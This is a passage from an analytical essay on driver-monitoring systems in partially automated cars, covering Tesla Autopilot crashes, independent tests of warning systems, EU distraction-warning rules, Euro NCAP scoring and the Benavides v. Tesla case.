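Hands can also be on the wheel while the driver's attention is elsewhere. In January 2018, two months before the Mountain View crash, a Tesla on Autopilot ran into a parked fire engine in Culver City, California. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the driver said he was drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and that he kept in contact with the wheel while resting his hand on his knee. The NTSB attributed his lack of response to inattention and overreliance on the automation. Even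 if his account is accurate and the sensor registered every touch, the readings would have shown only where his hand was.

The Mountain View log contains a similar mismatch. Over the whole trip, the car detected no torque for 34% of the time that Autopilot was on, or at least seven minutes. It gave two visual warnings, one of them followed by an audible warning, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. In the last minute, the car detected no torque for 43% of the time, which leaves about 34 seconds when it did detect torque. If the driver was playing the game during that minute, as the NTSB thinks likely, he was producing the accepted sign of attention for much of it.

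The NTSB concluded that steering torque is an "ineffective surrogate measure of driver engagement", mainly because driving is a visual task and a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where the driver is looking. That seems right about attention, but torque is probably better evidence of readiness to steer. A driver who is already holding the wheel can steer sooner than one who has to reach for it, and in both earlier incidents the driver had his hands on the wheel and corrected the steering almost at once.

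### Why the car didn't ask for more attention

If Autopilot detected an error in its own system, it warned the driver immediately, whatever the timer showed. At Mountain View, the software did not detect that it had left its lane. It treated the gore as somewhere to drive and continued to steer. Because this failure was silent, the software had no information that would have triggered a warning when the driver most needed to watch the road.

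The timer couldn't make up for this, because the car stopped detecting torque about six seconds before impact and the limit was 180 seconds. Even the 15-second limit in the European rules of the time would have been too long. A limit of about three seconds might have caught this error, but it would also have caused constant false alarms.

Timed warnings can still help by keeping drivers attentive before anything goes wrong. The NTSB cites research by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in which prompting drivers after two seconds of disengagement kept them more attentive than prompting them after seven. In another NHTSA analysis, most crash events left drivers less than three seconds to notice a danger and react, so a driver who starts paying attention only when a warning sounds will often react too late.

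Suppose, as an invented example, that lane-centring software makes 1,000 serious errors and detects 800 of them. It warns the driver about each error it detects, and the driver corrects 95% of those. The other 200 errors are silent, and the driver corrects 60% of them. That leaves 40 detected errors and 80 silent ones uncorrected, so silent errors are a fifth of all errors but two-thirds of the uncorrected ones.

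Suppose the manufacturer improves the software so that it detects 900 errors. The number of errors that nobody corrects falls from 120 to 85. Because of this improvement, the manufacturer relaxes its monitoring of drivers on roads where the software detects no problem. Drivers there become less attentive and correct only 30% of the silent errors. The number that nobody corrects rises to 115, which removes most of the benefit. Detecting more errors is valuable, but it is a poor reason to demand less attention from drivers the rest of the time.

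In June 2018 Tesla shortened the time limits and made them depend on speed, from 60 seconds at 25 mph to 10 seconds at 90 mph. If the limit falls steadily between those speeds, it would be about 30 seconds at 64 mph. Tesla also added an immediate warning for drivers whose hands are off the wheel when the software detects an unusual lane line, or finds neither a valid lane nor a vehicle ahead.

The immediate warning alerts the driver to some errors. It might have worked at Mountain View if the software had recognised the lines around the gore as unusual, but it would not have sounded if the software had accepted them as an ordinary lane. For about the first two seconds there was also a vehicle ahead, which would have ruled out a warning based on the lack of a valid lane.

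Tesla held that the driver is responsible for these situations. Before using the steering function, drivers had to acknowledge a notice telling them to keep their hands on the wheel and not to use the function where lane markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous". Tesla told the NTSB that limits on where a system may operate don't apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. It also said that a driver who stayed attentive and ready to take control could use Autopilot safely on divided and undivided roads.

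The NTSB disagreed, arguing that people are poor at monitoring automation for long periods, that misuse was therefore foreseeable, and that Tesla should restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. In 2017, after a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB had recommended that six manufacturers find a better way to sense whether drivers are engaged. By the time of the Mountain View report, Tesla was the only one that hadn't formally replied. *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, which discusses the NTSB's findings from a human factors perspective, also calls for minimum requirements for the interface between driver and car.

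The disagreement is partly about how much a notice can do. The driver at Mountain View was about as well informed as a driver can be. He knew the road and the fault, and had reported the fault to a friend in writing. Four days later, he still seems to have been looking away from the road. His case suggests that drivers need more than information, although one case can't show how often information is enough.

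### Testing the warnings

Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020), researchers at Duke University, tested whether cars warn their drivers when the lane markings are confusing. For *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, they rented three Model 3s and ran each test with all three. The driver pretended to be distracted and took over only when safety required it or the car asked for a hand on the wheel.

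One test imitated roadworks on a closed track. Each car drove at 25 mph towards a yellow line that directed the right-hand lane into the middle one. The old white lines were still visible, and seven traffic cones blocked the way ahead. The researchers expected every car to warn its driver and steer clear.

| | Avoided the cones | Warned the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Car 2 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
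| Car 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The driver got no warning in 14 of the 30 controlled trials (47%). Car 2 is the most worrying because it headed for the cones every time and gave no warning in at least seven of its ten trials. Cars 1 and 3 also often gave no warning, but they took the correct path, so the missing warnings did less harm.

On a motorway at 70 mph, the researchers let go of the wheel and timed how long each car took to prompt them to hold it. According to Tesla's documentation, the limit at that speed should have been about 25 seconds. The average for each car was just over 30 seconds, partly because slower traffic sometimes lengthened the interval. Car 2 again differed from the others, with seven of its 23 hands-free cycles ending in unsafe driving, a category that included veering off the road onto a rumble strip. The other two cars had no such failures in 126 cycles.

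Three cars are too few to estimate how common cars like car 2 are, and the tests date from March 2020, several software generations ago. The tests still show that testing a single car can be misleading, because a regulator who tested only car 1 or car 3 would have found no failures to avoid the cones.

In a follow-up study, *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment*, Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang (2022) looked at how glare and worn markings affect advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS). They tested three cars of each of two 2021 models, which they call A and B without naming the makes. They made 240 runs along 4.5 miles of motorway, half with the sun high and half with it low. The driver again kept both hands off the wheel until the car prompted the driver to put them back.

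Model B prompted the driver to put a hand on the wheel about every 34 seconds, with little variation. Model A's intervals ranged from 16 to 130 seconds, and on eight runs it gave no prompt. The researchers couldn't explain Model A's variation. A driver of Model A would find it hard to learn from experience when the car requires hands on the wheel.

The evidence about glare is less clear. When the sun was in the camera's field of view, Model B produced 121 alerts with a low sun and 44 with a high one, while Model A's numbers hardly differed (28 and 24). The researchers suggest that Model B may adapt by alerting the driver more often when glare raises the risk. But Model B's total alerts, with or without the sun in view, were only 9% higher in the low-sun runs (317 against 292) and came at nearly regular intervals. The larger gap when the sun was in view may simply be because a low sun was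 in view for more of the drive.

The researchers also sent the cars towards an inflatable pedestrian crossing a test track at walking pace, with either normal or degraded lane markings. Model A failed to detect the pedestrian in all 120 trials. Model B showed a pedestrian icon in 122 of 123 trials and braked in 103, but in 63% of the trials the driver got no alert apart from the icon.

Model B gave its standard hands-on-wheel alerts only where the markings were degraded, which suggests that its software prompts the driver for more attention when it has trouble detecting the lines. But one car gave three times as many alerts as another, and the third gave no standard alerts at all. Worn markings had no apparent effect on automatic braking, and all three times a car accelerated in the presence of the pedestrian, the markings were clear, so worn markings were not the main danger in this test.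 No car hit the pedestrian, but a system that prompted for extra attention only on worn markings would not have done so on those three occasions.

### Cabin cameras and attention that depends on traffic

Tesla now relies less on torque. In the United States, its more advanced Level 2 system is called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. According to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, citing the news site Electrek, Tesla switched to monitoring FSD drivers with a cabin camera in 2024 and has since let them keep their hands off the wheel at any speed.

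A camera requires fewer guesses about attention because it can record where the driver is looking, without relying on the hands. It also doesn't depend on the software detecting its own mistakes. If the Mountain View driver was looking down at his phone, a camera system that allowed only a few seconds of looking away could have prompted him to look up before the car reached the gore, even though the software hadn't detected a problem with the lane.

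Other manufacturers also had weak safeguards. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, published ratings of 14 partial-automation systems. Fortune (2024) reported that only one, in a Lexus, was rated adequate, while two were rated marginal and the rest, including Tesla's, poor. That month, a car under partial automation hit a stopped vehicle in a fatal crash in Philadelphia. The NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* lists alcohol, the limitations of driver monitoring and deficiencies in how Ford had implemented its system among the matters examined. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* also notes that no performance standards exist for driver monitoring in partial automation.

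UA.News reports that Tesla has relaxed its reminders to FSD drivers in the United States. At a shareholder meeting in November 2025, chief executive Elon Musk said the company would effectively allow drivers to text within a month or two. A month later, a Tesla owner asked whether a new version of FSD allowed this, and Musk replied that it depended on the road situation. Texting at the wheel is illegal in 49 states, and Tesla's terms hold the driver responsible. In the reported remarks, Musk did not explain how the software would determine that the situation was safe enough.

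There is a reasonable case for varying the attention a system requires according to traffic. Looking away for three seconds is less risky in a slow queue on a straight road than at a busy junction, and a system that does not adjust for the difference will bother drivers needlessly, like the glance-only system in the touchscreen example.

However, the car's estimate of how much attention the road requires comes from the same software that may be misreading the road. At Mountain View, the software already took account of the divided highway, the speed and the car ahead when it set a limit of three minutes. Those facts were all correct when the car began to steer towards the gore, but none of them indicated that it was steering the wrong way.

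NHTSA is examining a related problem in engineering analysis EA26002, which concerns FSD crashes in poor visibility and whether the system detects such conditions. If the software doesn't detect that a camera image is poor, it can't warn the driver and may even class the road ahead as empty. As part of the analysis, NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain several marketing claims, including Musk's post about texting. This request is not a finding that the software is defective or caused a particular crash.

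In Europe, the rules for the same system are becoming stricter. UA.News reports that the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, has approved an update that warns inattentive drivers earlier. Drivers must keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, where the law allows such speeds. The system counts distraction during a manoeuvre as a full violation. The RDW tested the update on its own track and on public roads and reported no negative or unforeseen consequences. It has not disclosed details of some further measures against misuse. Ten other countries have recognised the approval, but EU-wide approval still requires a vote by member states.

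Speed and planned manoeuvres are more reliable grounds for requiring the driver's attention than the apparent state of the traffic. A car measures its own speed accurately and its software records any lane change it plans, so neither depends on reading the road correctly. But neither would have helped at Mountain View. The car hit the barrier at 114 km/h, below the Dutch threshold, and if the software mistook the gore for its lane, it had no manoeuvre to register. Only the earlier warnings could have made a difference, and only if they had come within about six seconds or had kept the driver's eyes on the road beforehand.

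## Glances at the touchscreen counted as distraction

The windscreen starts to mist up at 60 km/h, and the driver spends four seconds finding the demister in a touchscreen menu. Just before the driver presses the button, the car beeps and displays a distraction warning, although the driver was trying to see the road better.

This driver is invented, but European law now requires warnings of this kind. *Neues Überwachungssystem ab sofort Pflicht* (auto motor und sport, 2026) reports that every newly registered car in the European Union has needed an advanced driver distraction warning system since 7 July 2026. Newly developed models have needed one since July 2024. Nearly all manufacturers use an infrared camera that faces the driver.

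Delegated Regulation 2023/2590 sets the technical rules, which also cover vans, buses and lorries. The EEA Joint Committee (2024) decided to add it to the agreement that links Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein to the EU market. In March 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a counterpart, UN Regulation No 183. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025), the UN regulation is based on the European text and also concerns prolonged looks away from the driving task.

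Like driving automation, a distraction warning estimates the driver's condition, even when the driver is steering. It isn't driving automation itself because it doesn't steer or brake. The car may turn the warning off while partial automation is on, provided the automation has its own appropriate driver monitoring system.

### Where and how long a driver may look

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) define three areas by their direction from a standard eye position, which is 635 mm above a reference point on the driver's seat.

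| Area | What it covers | Must the car warn about a long look? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The roof, and anything in the cabin more than 55° to the left or right of straight ahead | No |
| 2 | The windscreen and windows, with a margin of 10° around them | No |
| 3 | Anything below a plane that slopes 30° down from the eyes, apart from areas 1 and 2 | Yes |

Manufacturers may move parts of areas 1 and 2 into area 3. The driver's lap is in area 3, but a touchscreen may not be. At 70 cm ahead of the eyes, the sloping plane is about 40 cm below eye level. A driver scrolling through podcasts is looking into area 3 if the screen is low, but may not be if the list is near the top of a tall screen.

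At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who looks into area 3 for longer than 3.5 seconds. From 20 km/h the limit is six seconds. Manufacturers can warn sooner, and they can add up to 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions that they have described to the approval authority. The limits allow a car to cover these distances before a warning is due:

| Speed | Limit | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6 s | 33 m |
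| 49 km/h | 6 s | 82 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 s | 49 m |
| 130 km/h | 3.5 s | 126 m |

A driver just below 50 km/h can therefore travel further without a warning than a driver at 80 km/h, who covers 78 metres in 3.5 seconds. In a letter to the Commission about the draft rule, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2023) called it incomprehensible to allow longer distraction at speeds typical of towns, where pedestrians and cyclists are common. It also complained that the draft effectively covered only people's laps and feet and the same zone on the passenger's side, leaving out the dashboard and the touchscreen. The adopted rule's test includes both, but the six-second limit remains.

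The European Commission explained in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023 supplementing Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2023) that it had aimed for realistic and attainable requirements because drivers and seating positions vary widely and the technology is immature. For the same reason, the rule covers only long looks. A very brief glance out of area 3 doesn't reset the timer, but a proper look at the road does. A driver who repeatedly looks at the screen for three seconds and then at the road for one may therefore never get a warning. The Commission intends to adopt further requirements by July 2027, covering intermittent distraction, mental distraction and looking towards the rear seats.

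The warning must be visual and also audible, haptic (such as a vibrating steering wheel) or both. It may intensify until the driver looks up. Manufacturers may adapt it to the driver's earlier behaviour, the road or the weather, and may silence it while another system is warning of imminent danger. They must let the driver switch off the warning or the whole system, but both come back on each time the driver starts the car.

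The system must not identify the driver and may keep only the data it needs to function, which limits the harm from a misreading. A driver who glances at the touchscreen to turn on the demister gets an unwelcome beep, but the warning system shouldn't build up a lasting record of them as inattentive.

### A test that counts misses

Before approving a model, an authority or its technical service runs a spot check in which at least one test driver deliberately looks away from the road. The driver stares at up to 14 kinds of place, including the lap, the gear shifter, the instrument cluster, the climate controls and the infotainment display, where these exist and lie within area 3. The driver stares at each place at least once at 20 to 35 km/h and at least once at 50 to 65 km/h. Before each stare, the system must have classed the driver as attentive for at least 15 seconds.

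A stare counts as a miss if no warning comes within 4 seconds at the higher speed or 6.5 seconds at the lower one, half a second more than the legal limit in each case. After a miss, the driver repeats the test up to twice, with a different distracting action each time. The system fails only if it misses both repeats too. The European Commission justified the repeats by pointing out that interpreting human behaviour always involves some uncertainty.

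The repeats make the test fairly easy to pass. If a system misses one stare in ten at random, it misses three in a row with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. Over 28 combinations of place and speed, its chance of passing is 0.999²⁸, or about 97%. A system that misses three stares in ten still passes 46% of the time. Real misses probably cluster at particular places, such as a corner that the camera can't resolve, which makes them easier for the test to detect.

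The spot check counts misses but not false alarms. The regulation requires manufacturers to minimise false alarms in real driving and to document tests with human drivers, but it sets no maximum rate. A car that beeped after the driver looked at a speedometer in area 3 for one second could pass. This gives manufacturers a reason to make the system too sensitive, although the risk of annoying customers is a reason to make it less sensitive.

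### From gaze to distraction

The regulation requires the system to determine when the driver's visual attention isn't on driving. The camera measures where the eyes point and for how long, but the required limits don't take account of why the driver is looking there. Gaze is a closer proxy for attention than the steering force that Autopilot used at Mountain View. But a driver can look into area 3 for the sake of driving, as with the misted windscreen, and a driver who looks through the windscreen while thinking about something else gets no warning.

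Manufacturers knew about this problem before the rule existed. For the European Commission's *Report on Advanced Driver Distraction Warning systems*, the research organisation TRL consulted seven carmakers, six suppliers and Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars. Carmakers told TRL that their systems still produced too many false alarms and misses. One difficulty was that drivers have to look at many things besides the road ahead. A driver waiting to turn onto a busy road may look out of a side window for a long time to find a gap, and the software may misclassify this as talking to a passenger.

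Some manufacturers had begun to use the indicator and the car's speed to tell these apart. As with faded lane markings, the remedy is to give the software more information. It should work fairly well at a junction, where low speed and an active indicator make it fairly clear what the driver is doing. Glances at the touchscreen are harder to interpret, because neither speed nor the indicator shows whether the driver wants the demister or a podcast. The car's software does have that information, since it records which menu is open. The regulation allows manufacturers to add warnings based on extra information about the driver's behaviour, but they must still meet the basic limits.

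*Technical support to assess the upgrades necessary to the advanced driver distraction* (Laxton, Oliveira and colleagues, 2022), a second consultation, gathered the views of 21 organisations and helped to shape the rule. Most favoured grading the places where a driver might look by how easily a system could avoid false alarms. They wanted warnings mainly for looking down at the lap or the passenger footwell, where this was easy. Instruments and mirrors were harder, partly because a phone in a dashboard cradle is so close to things that drivers need to see. The most common suggestion for a time limit was four seconds, which some expressed as "3+1". The limits seem to be based as much on what the systems could do reliably as on where the danger begins.

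Laxton and colleagues also describe an alternative by Kircher and Ahlstrom called minimum required attention, under which drivers are attentive if they have taken in enough information for the situation. Software keeps a separate store for each thing the driver needs to monitor, such as the road ahead, a mirror or the speedometer. Each store fills while the driver looks at its target and drains while the driver looks elsewhere, and the driver counts as inattentive when any store is empty. Some targets are included only when the road situation requires them, such as a mirror near a slip road.

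Under this approach, a driver who had just taken a good look at a clear road could spend a moment on the demister without counting as inattentive, while one who stared at the lorry in front could count as inattentive for neglecting the mirrors. This seems closer to what people mean by attention, and it doesn't require the software to guess the driver's purpose. However, Laxton and colleagues note that the theory doesn't specify actual limits. The approach would also make the car depend on its own reading of the road, and that reading failed at Mountain View.

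### False alarms on the road

*EU verscherpt tik-op-de-vinger-beleid in auto's*, an article in the Dutch magazine Autovisie, describes needless warnings that the magazine's testers received. Some cars beeped when the testers looked briefly to the right to check that a junction was clear. Others beeped because the driver's hand on top of the steering wheel, or the turned wheel itself, blocked the camera. Richard Schram of Euro NCAP told the magazine that some systems worked on test tracks but were poorly developed for public roads and irritated drivers too much.

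The regulation doesn't require either of these warnings. A driver checking a junction is looking through a window, and for a blocked camera it requires only a visual signal, and only when the blockage lasts. So the warnings must come from the manufacturers' own designs or from errors in estimating gaze. For example, a camera that relies on head position may misjudge where a driver is looking when they turn their head and eyes by different amounts.

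Autovisie's testers also got warnings for using the touchscreen. Here the law conflicts with the car's design, because the manufacturer puts ordinary controls on the screen and the car then warns drivers for using them. Tarmo Tähepõld, who edits an Estonian motoring site, makes the same complaint in ERR News' *Driver warning systems mandatory for all new vehicles in Estonia from July*. He adds that the repeated glances needed for overtaking can trigger some systems, and that drivers either switch off over-sensitive ones or stop noticing the beeps.

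These are the impressions of a few testers and commentators, and none of them gives a rate. Laxton and colleagues found little systematic research on the validity and reliability of these systems, and the companies TRL consulted had no common standard for how often a system should be right. This section therefore uses an invented example in place of measurements.

Suppose a system detects 95% of distractions and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks when the driver is attentive. If it checks the driver 1,000 times and the driver is distracted in five of those checks, it will give an average of 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 correct warnings and 0.01 × 995 = 9.95 false ones, so about two warnings in three are false. With one check every ten seconds, the driver would get a false warning roughly every 17 minutes.

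Better detection, which the official spot check measures, would barely reduce the share of warnings that are false. Catching all five distractions would lower it from 68% to 67%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would lower it to 51%. For only one warning in ten to be false, the system could raise at most one false alarm in about 1,900 attentive checks.

The share of warnings that are false also depends on who is driving. If another driver is distracted in 50 of the 1,000 checks, the same system gives that driver 47.5 correct warnings and 9.5 false ones, so only one in six is false. Most warnings would therefore be false for careful drivers but correct for careless ones. Careful drivers have more reason to switch the system off, and they lose less by doing so.

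### Drivers with narrow eyes

A camera may also work less well for some faces than for others. TRL's report for the European Commission lists eye shape, squinting, make-up and glasses among the things that can hide the eyes from the camera. This shows that developers regarded eye shape as a possible cause of error, but it doesn't establish that a system misjudged any particular driver or how often that happens.

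Such an error could arise if, for example, software treated an eye as closing whenever the gap between the lids fell below 5 mm. A driver whose eyes normally open 12 mm would have to close them by more than half to cross that threshold, but a driver whose eyes open 6 mm would have to close them by only a sixth. The second driver might get drowsiness warnings while wide awake. Software could avoid this by measuring eye closure relative to each driver's normal opening, and the European rule allows a distraction system up to a minute of driving to calibrate itself.

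The European spot check would probably not reveal this kind of problem, because it requires only one test driver, who by default has no beard and wears no glasses, hat or mask. Manufacturers must submit evidence that the system works for a representative part of the driving population, so protection for other drivers depends mainly on the quality of the manufacturers' documents. Euro NCAP is more specific. It gives points for driver monitoring only if the system works with eye openings from 6 to 12 mm and across the full range of skin complexions.

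### Are long glances dangerous whatever their purpose?

A defender of the rule can reply that the warning to the driver with the misted windscreen wasn't false. At 50 km/h, the car travels 49 metres during a 3.5-second glance at the touchscreen, and the driver won't see a child step into the road, whether they are looking for the demister or a podcast.

Decent evidence supports this reply. Laxton and colleagues cite an analysis of everyday driving by Klauer and colleagues, in which looking away for more than two seconds in total significantly raised the risk of a crash or near-crash, while looking away for less did not. According to TRL, the total was measured over a six-second window. ETSC cites work by Liang and colleagues that linked glances of over two seconds to a doubling of collision risk. By these figures, allowing 3.5 seconds is already generous.

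Most ordinary tasks also require much shorter glances. Laxton and colleagues describe a study by Bucsuházy and colleagues in which drivers in city traffic looked at their mirrors for 1.2 seconds on average. They looked away for 0.9 seconds when using a navigation system without spoken directions and 0.6 seconds when using one with them. In another study, ten drivers on a 25-kilometre route looked away from the road 14.3% of the time with a navigation device and 6.7% without one, but very few glances at the device lasted more than two seconds.

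US guidelines for in-car devices reflect the same concern. Glances during a task should average no more than two seconds, no more than 15% of them should last longer than two seconds, and they should total no more than 12 seconds. A driver using a control that meets these guidelines should rarely look down for 3.5 seconds at a stretch. So if an ordinary control triggers the warning, either the driver looked down for longer than necessary or the control is badly designed.

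The studies show that long glances are correlated with crashes, but drivers who take long glances may also be less careful in other ways. TRL also points out that the two-second figure comes from people using phones or in-car devices, who were usually looking down, with their hands and minds occupied. It may not apply to someone looking through the side of the windscreen, who can still see the road in their peripheral vision. The evidence therefore supports warnings about the touchscreen more strongly than warnings at junctions.

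In the case of the misted windscreen, the car correctly identified the danger but misjudged the driver. "Eyes on the road" would have been an accurate message, whereas "You are distracted" is a claim about the driver's mind that the camera can't support. The regulation lets manufacturers choose the wording.

In MOPO's *Kamera-Pflicht bei Neuwagen* (2026), Michael Praxenthaler, a traffic psychologist at the insurer Allianz, says field studies have found better gaze behaviour with distraction warning systems, but nobody has yet shown a lower risk of crashes in real traffic. He adds that the systems are no substitute for controls that distract drivers less.

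### Euro NCAP's points for warnings and controls

Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary for manufacturers. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2025), in force since January 2026, offers 25 points for driver monitoring and 5 for the design of the controls. A monitoring system can earn points only if it is on at the start of every journey and cannot be turned off with a single quick push of a button.

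At speeds of 20 km/h or more, the protocol counts a single look away of 3 to 4 seconds as a long distraction, which is stricter than the law in towns. It also counts looks away that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. A driver who alternates three seconds on the screen with one on the road would reach that total after 13 seconds.

Euro NCAP takes some account of why drivers look away from the road by treating mirrors and instruments as driving-related. When a driver looks at a mirror for a long time, manufacturers get no points for a warning, but they do get points if the car prepares to intervene, for example by making its collision warning or automatic braking respond at least 0.2 seconds sooner. At 50 km/h, a car travels nearly 3 metres in that time. This is sensible when the car can't be sure the driver is distracted, because an attentive driver won't notice the change unless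 the car then reacts to a harmless obstacle. For a long look at the touchscreen, Euro NCAP splits the points equally between warning the driver and preparing to intervene.

However, the purpose of a glance is still inferred from where the driver looks. The whole infotainment system counts as unrelated to driving, including the demister. One long look at a side window also counts as unrelated to driving, although repeated short looks count as driving-related. A driver who rolls towards a junction at 25 km/h while watching for a gap could therefore still get a warning.

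Two other provisions should reduce annoyance. A car that both warns the driver and prepares to intervene may stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first. If something blocks the camera, such as a hand on the wheel, the car must inform the driver within ten seconds but may use sound only once per journey. Schram told Autovisie that cars should really wait ten minutes before beeping about a blocked camera.

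The points for controls address the cause of the conflict. Indicators, hazard lights, the horn and the gear selector need physical controls. The front demister and the temperature need either a physical control or a touch control that is always accessible. An on-screen button should normally measure at least 10 by 10 mm. Seat heating can be up to two steps into a menu. The protocol requires voice control for entering an address. A manufacturer that hides the front demister in a menu loses the half point that covers wipers, mirrors and demisting together.

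A physical knob would have helped the driver with the misted windscreen more than a better camera would, because a driver can find a knob by touch. A button that is always on the touchscreen is quicker to reach than one in a menu, but the driver still has to look at it. The incentive to keep controls out of menus is also small, since a manufacturer could put every control in a menu and lose only 5 of the 30 points for driver engagement.

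## The Key Largo crash and the meaning of a pressed accelerator

After dark on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it with his foot still on the accelerator. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with severe injuries.

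McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. But he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and the car treated this as a decision to keep going.

### The last minute

Before the trial, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida issued the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which separates the facts both sides accepted from those they disputed.

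The crash happened at a T-junction on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with almost no lighting. On such roads, Autopilot limited the cruise control to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator to go faster, but never beyond 20% of its travel, and Autopilot stays engaged at that level.

When a driver overrides the cruise control for six seconds, the dashboard displays a warning that cruise control will not brake. McGee's car displayed this warning about 66 seconds before the crash. At 62 mph, a car travels 1.8 km in that time. The car kept steering while he pressed the accelerator, as Tesla had designed it to.

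While McGee was reaching for his phone, the car detected the stop sign, the line on the road, the end of the drivable surface, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot aborted 1.65 seconds before impact, about 46 metres from the Tahoe, with a visual alert and no stated cause.

| Function | What happened after McGee pressed the accelerator |
|---|---|
| 45 mph limit | Overridden until he released the pedal |
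| Braking by the cruise control | Unavailable, according to the dashboard message |
| Steering | Continued until Autopilot aborted |
| Forward collision warning | Did not activate |
| Automatic emergency braking | Did not activate; the two sides disagreed about whether the pedal had disabled it |

Describing Autopilot as simply on or off is therefore misleading. Tesla (2025) wrote in its post-trial motion that in the final moments "McGee was driving the car; the car wasn't driving itself". That is roughly right about the speed, but both sides had accepted that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree.

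The pressed accelerator may not explain why the emergency braking failed to act. According to Tesla, such systems in 2019 reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the car's own lane, whereas the Tahoe was side-on and off the road. Tesla says the car detected the Tahoe and the other hazards in "shadow mode", which collected data to develop future features but could not brake or steer.

If McGee had lifted his foot from the accelerator early enough, the cruise control would have slowed the car to its set speed of 45 mph. But it didn't stop for stop signs, as he knew, so the car might still have gone through the junction, with about half the energy it had at 62 mph. Pressing the accelerator made the crash more violent, but the car might have crashed even if he hadn't pressed it.

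McGee accepted that it was his job to watch for stop signs and that the car couldn't stop in all circumstances. He also testified that he thought it would stop for a parked car and help him avoid collisions. A driver can hold both beliefs, taking responsibility for stopping at the junction while relying on the car to prevent a crash.

### Why the accelerator outranks the car

Suppose a car with a lorry close behind it brakes hard on a motorway because its software has mistaken the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle. The driver can see that the road is clear and needs to cancel the braking at once. If the accelerator always overrides the automation, one press is enough, and the software doesn't need to work out what the driver is thinking. Some drivers keep a foot near the pedal for this reason.

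The rule also suits a system whose driver is legally responsible, since it would be odd to blame drivers for being hit from behind if the car had ignored their attempt to stop it braking. Tesla cites industry guidance that drivers of Level 2 cars should be able to override the system when they judge it necessary. It also warns that broader automatic braking would make cars brake for "phantom threats".

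But the rule gives the same meaning to presses made for different reasons. The driver may be overriding unwanted braking, asking for more speed on an empty road, or resting a foot on the pedal without realizing it. In the first case, the driver has seen what the car is reacting to and disagrees with its reaction. In the other two, the press is not evidence of how the driver wants the car to respond to an obstacle that appears later.

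Timing helps to tell these apart. McGee was already pressing the accelerator when the dashboard message appeared, 66 seconds before the crash. He accepted that an attentive driver would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at 62 mph. So he didn't start pressing the pedal in response to the junction. If he held it down throughout, as the court's account suggests, he had decided on his speed on an open road, and the car kept applying that decision as it approached the junction.

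The car also had some information about where it was going. In a 2016 statement that appears in the court's order, Elon Musk said that without Autopilot's steering function, the car can't predict whether the driver is about to steer around an obstacle, so it brakes only at the last moment. With that function on, the computer can predict the car's probable path and brake earlier and more gently. He was describing braking in general, and the order doesn't establish that McGee's car worked this way. Still, his reasoning makes the override look odd, because McGee's car was steering itself and didn't need to guess whether he would swerve, yet it let him override its speed control as though he had a plan.

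Replacing the rule with a guess would be hard, however, because most drivers who press the accelerator know what they are doing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car detects something ahead 10,000 times while its driver is pressing the pedal. In 9,990 of those cases the driver has seen the object or there is nothing there, and in the other ten the driver hasn't noticed a real danger. A car that braked every time would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

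More signals would improve the guess. Suppose that 90% of the drivers in the larger group steer or change their pressure on the pedal within a few seconds, but only 5% of those who haven't noticed the danger do so. Among the drivers who do neither, 999 are aware of the danger and 9.5 aren't, or about one unaware driver in 106. Suppose also that a cabin camera shows 2% of these aware drivers and 90% of the unaware ones looking down. About 20 aware drivers and 8.6 unaware ones then match both signals, so the chance that such a driver hasn't noticed the danger is about 30%. This assumes that the two signals are independent within each group, which is doubtful.

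A 30% chance would justify a loud warning, and perhaps a gentle reduction in power, but hard braking in front of a lorry would be harder to defend. So a car could let the driver overrule it and still check whether he intends a press that began some time ago. The message on McGee's dashboard was only visual and appeared about a minute before it was needed. It described how the cruise control would behave but could not warn him that the road was about to end.

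### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. A separate claim against McGee was settled for an undisclosed sum, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Because the victims weren't in the car, Tesla couldn't argue that they had accepted the risks of using Autopilot.

The plaintiffs claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately and that the design was defective in three ways:

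- **Where Autopilot worked.** The owner's manual said that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. Tesla repeated its position that this choice was the driver's, and added that only one model on sale in 2019, a Cadillac with hands-free steering, restricted its system to mapped roads.
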